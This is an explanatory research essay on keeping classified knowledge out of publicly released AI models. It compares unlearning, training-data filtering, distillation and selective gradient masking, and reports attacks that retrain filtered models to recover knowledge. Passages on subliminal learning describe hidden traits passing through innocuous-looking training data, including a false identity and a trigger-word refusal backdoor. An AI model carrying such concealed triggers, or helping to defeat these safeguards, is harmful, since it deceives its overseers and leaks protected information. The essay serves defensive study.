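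The material is also unusually easy to separate. An invented author's birthplace can't be inferred from the model's other knowledge, so it can be deleted with little damage to the rest and can't be reconstructed afterwards. A weapons secret is connected to published physics, engineering and history that the laboratory would want the model to keep, so deleting one fact may achieve little, as Rollings and Oard found with sentences in documents. The unlearning studies mostly test whether a model can still state a fact from the forget set, and seldom whether it can infer the fact from the retain set.

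These studies tested unlearning on models with at most about 8 billion weights, and Sadhu and colleagues note that they have not verified their method on anything larger. The models gave short answers, continued passages or chose among four options. A stronger model that reasons in many steps has more ways to reach a conclusion from pieces of information that each look harmless.

Every study also began with a complete list of what the model should forget. An agency would have to make that list itself, and its reviewers would miss some secrets, as they have in documents. Testing the model with random questions would not make up for those omissions, because even if no answer revealed a secret, the test would only set an upper limit on how much secret knowledge remains. The most important questions would be classified, so outside researchers could not see them or repeat the test.

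## Training a separate model for release

Unlearning edits the secret model itself, so the releaser has to trust that the edit fully removed the secrets. An agency could instead keep that model on its classified network and train another for the public, much as an author types a tearline into an empty file. The new model would contain only what its own training put there, and reviewers could read the training text to check it for secrets.

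### Training only on cleared text

The most direct method is to train the public model from scratch on text that reviewers or their software have cleared. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using biology from published papers, related to biological weapons, as a stand-in for secrets. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens each, and used a two-stage filter to keep this material out of the training text for some of them.

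The filter starts with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the forbidden subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 91% of the total, go straight into the training set. A small language model, trained on about 200,000 labelled documents, then classifies the rest by whether they actually deal with the subject. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list had caught, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a final phase with more scientific text. A lighter version used the classifier only in the final phase, and removed 5.0% of documents there. Even running both stages throughout added less than 1% to the computing required.

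The table gives the share of questions the models answered correctly. Guessing would score 25% on the forbidden subject.

| Training text | Forbidden subject, options shown | Forbidden subject, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Lighter filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the models down to about the level of guessing when they could not compare the answer options. When they could, they still scored roughly ten points above guessing, which may partly reflect skill at multiple-choice tests.

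The researchers then trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers on the forbidden subject, and the models resisted learning it throughout. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. Rounding the weights should not help an attacker either, because it can only restore knowledge that a model learned in training.

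The attack took 17 hours on two processors, so a lack of computing power would not stop an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the obstacle, since the public dataset they used had cost its makers more than $200,000. Training text about a state secret would be much harder to get, and an attacker who already had the classified papers would hardly need the model. In that respect, their test was harsher than any attack a released model would face.

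### What gets past a filter

A model trained on cleared text contains no redacted passages for anyone to uncover, but it inherits every mistake made by the people and programs that cleared the text. In a test with about 10,800 documents on the forbidden subject, the word list caught 98% and missed around 190. Only 44% of the documents it flagged were on that subject. Experts and another AI model labeled the test documents, so the figures can't include documents on the subject that neither recognized. The list also depends on vocabulary, and a diplomatic cable that reveals a weapons depot by naming a base may contain no technical terms.

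Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran into a related problem in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, when they tried to filter text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. They had no labelled documents to test their filters on, so they had AI models write harmful and harmless examples. The best filter on this test was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written rules. It was too expensive to run on all the training text, so they used it only to check what a smaller model had flagged. The model they trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on dangerous questions than one trained without any filter.

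The smaller filter worked better alone. It reduced accuracy on the dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on general knowledge, science, code or prose. Since guessing gives 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the lost accuracy.

An agency could test a filter better, because it has decades of real classified documents. But a filter trained on those documents would learn secrets itself, so it would have to stay on the classified network.

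Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the question, their filtered models used it as well as the unfiltered one did. None of the safeguards they tried withstood a combination of further training and supplied passages. A foreign intelligence service with a stolen report could therefore still use a filtered model to explain it. A capable model might also work out a secret from cleared facts that imply it, as human readers do in the mosaic effect.

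The larger drawback is that the model would be less useful. The filtered models did well on tests of general knowledge, but a government laboratory would release a model to share what the laboratory itself knows. A model trained only on public text would lack that knowledge, just as commercial models do. Training from scratch is also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues had a computing contract of $476,000, and their models were still weaker than other open models of the same size.

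A laboratory could save most of that money by further training an existing public model on its own cleared reports. Reviewers would then have to read only the laboratory's files, instead of hundreds of billions of tokens from the web. Anyone who compared the new weights with the original would find traces of only the cleared reports.

### Learning from the secret model's answers

An agency could give the public model more of the secret model's skill by asking the secret model for explanations, having reviewers check them, and training the public model on the ones they approve. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The public model, called the student, is trained only on approved explanations from the secret model, called the teacher, and never on the secret files.

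*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why the student should start with fresh weights. The researchers trained a model of 100 million weights on English and Korean and an identical one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, so a tester reading its answers would have concluded that it had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, because its old weights still held knowledge that its outputs didn't show. A student that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen any.

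An agency would have no model completely free of the secrets to copy, so the researchers also used unlearned models as teachers. The student models resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on how good the unlearning had been. In an arithmetic test, the teacher that produced the weakest improvement still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, a skill it should have lost, and only 62% of addition and subtraction problems, a skill it should have kept. The best teacher scored 1.3% and 80%.

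Since training a student from random weights costs a great deal, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it. Each weight *w* changes like this:

*w* becomes (1 − *α*) × *w* + *α* × *β* × *N*

Here *N* is a random number, *β* sets the size of the noise, and *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weight to replace. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged one. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the repaired model was as hard to reteach as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it took 60% to 80% as much computing.

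The method worked less well on a real public model, Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion weights. It made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's general knowledge score fell by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% as much as its original training used.

A government would have trouble reviewing this kind of distillation. The students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which can mean more than 50,000 numbers for each word, and nobody can read those for secrets. If the agency passed on only finished text, reviewers could read it, but there would be a lot of it. Lee and colleagues trained their small bilingual model on 2 billion tokens, or about 4 million pages at 500 tokens a page. The Energy Department's 44 reviewers would need about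 nine months to read that much at a minute a page, and the resulting model would be tiny. An agency would more likely train an existing public model on perhaps 10,000 approved answers, which the same team could read in a day.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Approved text may carry information that reviewers cannot see. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiment works. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and the punctuation between them, and train a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before the training.

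Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same weights, but not when they started from different random weights. In their mathematical explanation, the change that gives the teacher a preference for cats also slightly alters which numbers it tends to produce. Training a student with the same starting weights to imitate those numbers tends to move its weights in the same direction, which gives it the preference for cats too.

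The tiny letter shifts that Microsoft Word leaves after a redacted name leak information in a similar way. A reviewer who reads the page or the list of numbers finds nothing to cut.

How much this matters to a releaser depends on the conditions under which it happens, and researchers disagree about those. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small set of added weights on top of a frozen model, a common shortcut called LoRA, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording of the prompt. One student model named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4% of the time, up from 8.9%, when the question followed the same opening instruction as its training examples, but only 12.9% of the time without that instruction.

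Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, obtained the effect while training all the weights, and also between models with nothing obvious in common. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of small public models, and compared each student with control students trained on an ordinary teacher's numbers. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did, and the typical gain among those students.

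| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different design | 14% | 2.5 |

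Chance alone would seldom have put more than about 4% of students above every control, so the effect between unrelated models is real. It is usually small, though, and the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's language ability.

Shuffling the numbers would not reliably stop a student from acquiring the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, and OLMo students acquired 5% to 36%.

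Using a student from another company's model family does not guarantee that the teacher's hidden traits won't transfer either. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a teacher from Alibaba's Qwen family, instructed to claim a false identity, passed that identity on to a student from Google's Gemma family in all five cases tried. The training text did not contain the names of the false identities, and training on more of it made the transfer stronger.

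The signal may be concentrated in few enough tokens to find. In the sequences analysed for *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), about five tokens accounted for roughly 70% of the measurable difference between a biased and a neutral teacher. A releaser could look for such tokens by comparing the secret model with an ordinary one and leave them out of the training, but would need to know which trait to look for.

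A favourite animal is a broad habit, but a government would mostly be protecting facts. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to that case by training teachers on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Students that saw only the teachers' number lists improved by 3.2 percentage points on average. One student gained 3.5 points this way, but it also gained 2.0 from a teacher that had not studied the test. That 1.5-point gap is three questions out of 198, which could easily be luck. On a school science test, the same comparison gave a gap of 8.9 points, but number lists barely changed the scores of students in the Gemma family.

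The experiment's results on hidden behaviour were much clearer. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse any request that contained certain trigger words. Students trained on the teachers' text rarely inherited this behaviour, but one trained on the teacher's probabilities for ordinary requests refused 85.5% of the time when a request contained the trigger. An agency that distils a secret model should therefore train the student only on the teacher's text, and preferably use a student with different starting weights.

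None of these experiments passed on an identifiable fact through unrelated data, so a weapon secret is more likely to leak through answers about the weapon's field. Suppose there are three ways to build a component, and whenever a user proposes one particular method, the secret model gently recommends the other two. Each answer might be ordinary engineering advice, but a student model trained on thousands of them would learn that the method fails, and so would anyone who questioned the student. Distillation shares this weakness with tearlines, where one seemingly harmless phrase can point to the source.

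### Giving secrets their own weights

Officials mark classified reports paragraph by paragraph so that someone can later remove the secret portions. Ordinary training destroys that separation by spreading what a model learns from every paragraph over the same weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a project of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues used a method called selective gradient masking to try to keep what a model learns from sensitive text separate.

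Before training, they reserve a small part of the network for the sensitive subject. In their largest test it was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other units in each layer. When the model reads text marked as sensitive, the training rule changes to

*w* becomes *w* − *η* × *m* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *m* is 1 for a reserved weight and 0 for any other. The ordinary weights help to predict the sensitive text but learn nothing from it. On text that is certainly harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to manage without them. Everything else trains the whole network as usual. At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero and releases the rest, and can keep the full version for cleared staff.

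Shilov and colleagues first tried this on simple stories in English and Spanish, with a model of 64 million weights and Spanish as the sensitive subject. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unmarked, like classified documents that have lost their stamps. With 20% unmarked, the model trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish without protection. After the deletion, it performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was 965,000 / 144 million, or about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% for this model with up to 40% of the Spanish unmarked. By the same measure, a filter leaks 100%, because the model learns everything the filter misses.

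The unmarked Spanish did so little damage because the reserved weights had already learned some Spanish from the marked stories. This made them the most useful weights for predicting more Spanish, so training adjusted them most. Leakage also fell as the researchers increased the model's size from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging because the number of bad documents needed to influence an ordinary model seems to stay about the same as models grow, so larger models would need more accurate filters.

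In the second test, a model of 254 million weights learned from English Wikipedia, with biology as the sensitive subject. After deleting the reserved weights, the researchers counted how many steps of further training it took to bring the model's knowledge of biology back to normal:

| Method | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, a standard unlearning method | 50 |
| Filter that removed biology articles | 325 |
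| Filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

Masking matched the broad filter while preserving the model's knowledge of neighbouring sciences. It needed about 5% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same general ability.

Shilov and colleagues call these results a proof of concept. Their models are orders of magnitude smaller than leading models, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not what anyone could do with the knowledge. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English. Like filtering, the method would not stop a model from using a secret that a user types in.

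A larger test of a somewhat different method has followed. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked on public models that had already learned hazardous knowledge, including Qwen3.5 with 35 billion weights. These models consist partly of blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers added new experts, trained the router to send hazardous text to them, and let that text change only those experts. They then removed the new experts.

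Some of the knowledge remained in the original experts and in parts of the network that the method never changes, so they finished with a light round of unlearning. The Qwen model then answered 32.4% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, and 42.8% after more training on 250 million tokens of ordinary material. A model that had only undergone unlearning rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original's 83.2%. Even so, 42.8% is nearly a third of the way from guessing to the original score, which is a lot of hazardous knowledge to leave in a model whose weights anyone can download.

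Masking deletes the weights that hold the secret, so it avoids the worst failure of redacted files, in which the secret is covered but still there. Zhang and Henderson suggest that only the weights "attributable to the nuclear information" might count as secret, and masking could make that idea practical because the developer would know which weights those were. But the released model is still a cut-down copy of the secret one, and anything that leaks into the other weights during training stays there, much as Word's edit history stayed in the British dossier.

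The method also relies on classification markings, which the Energy Department's auditors often found to be wrong. Masking should work despite many such errors if other documents on the same subject are marked correctly. It would probably do little to protect the cable that names a base, because the model would treat it like any other cable and the ordinary weights would learn from it. Someone who knows that the base matters would still have to mark the cable before training starts.
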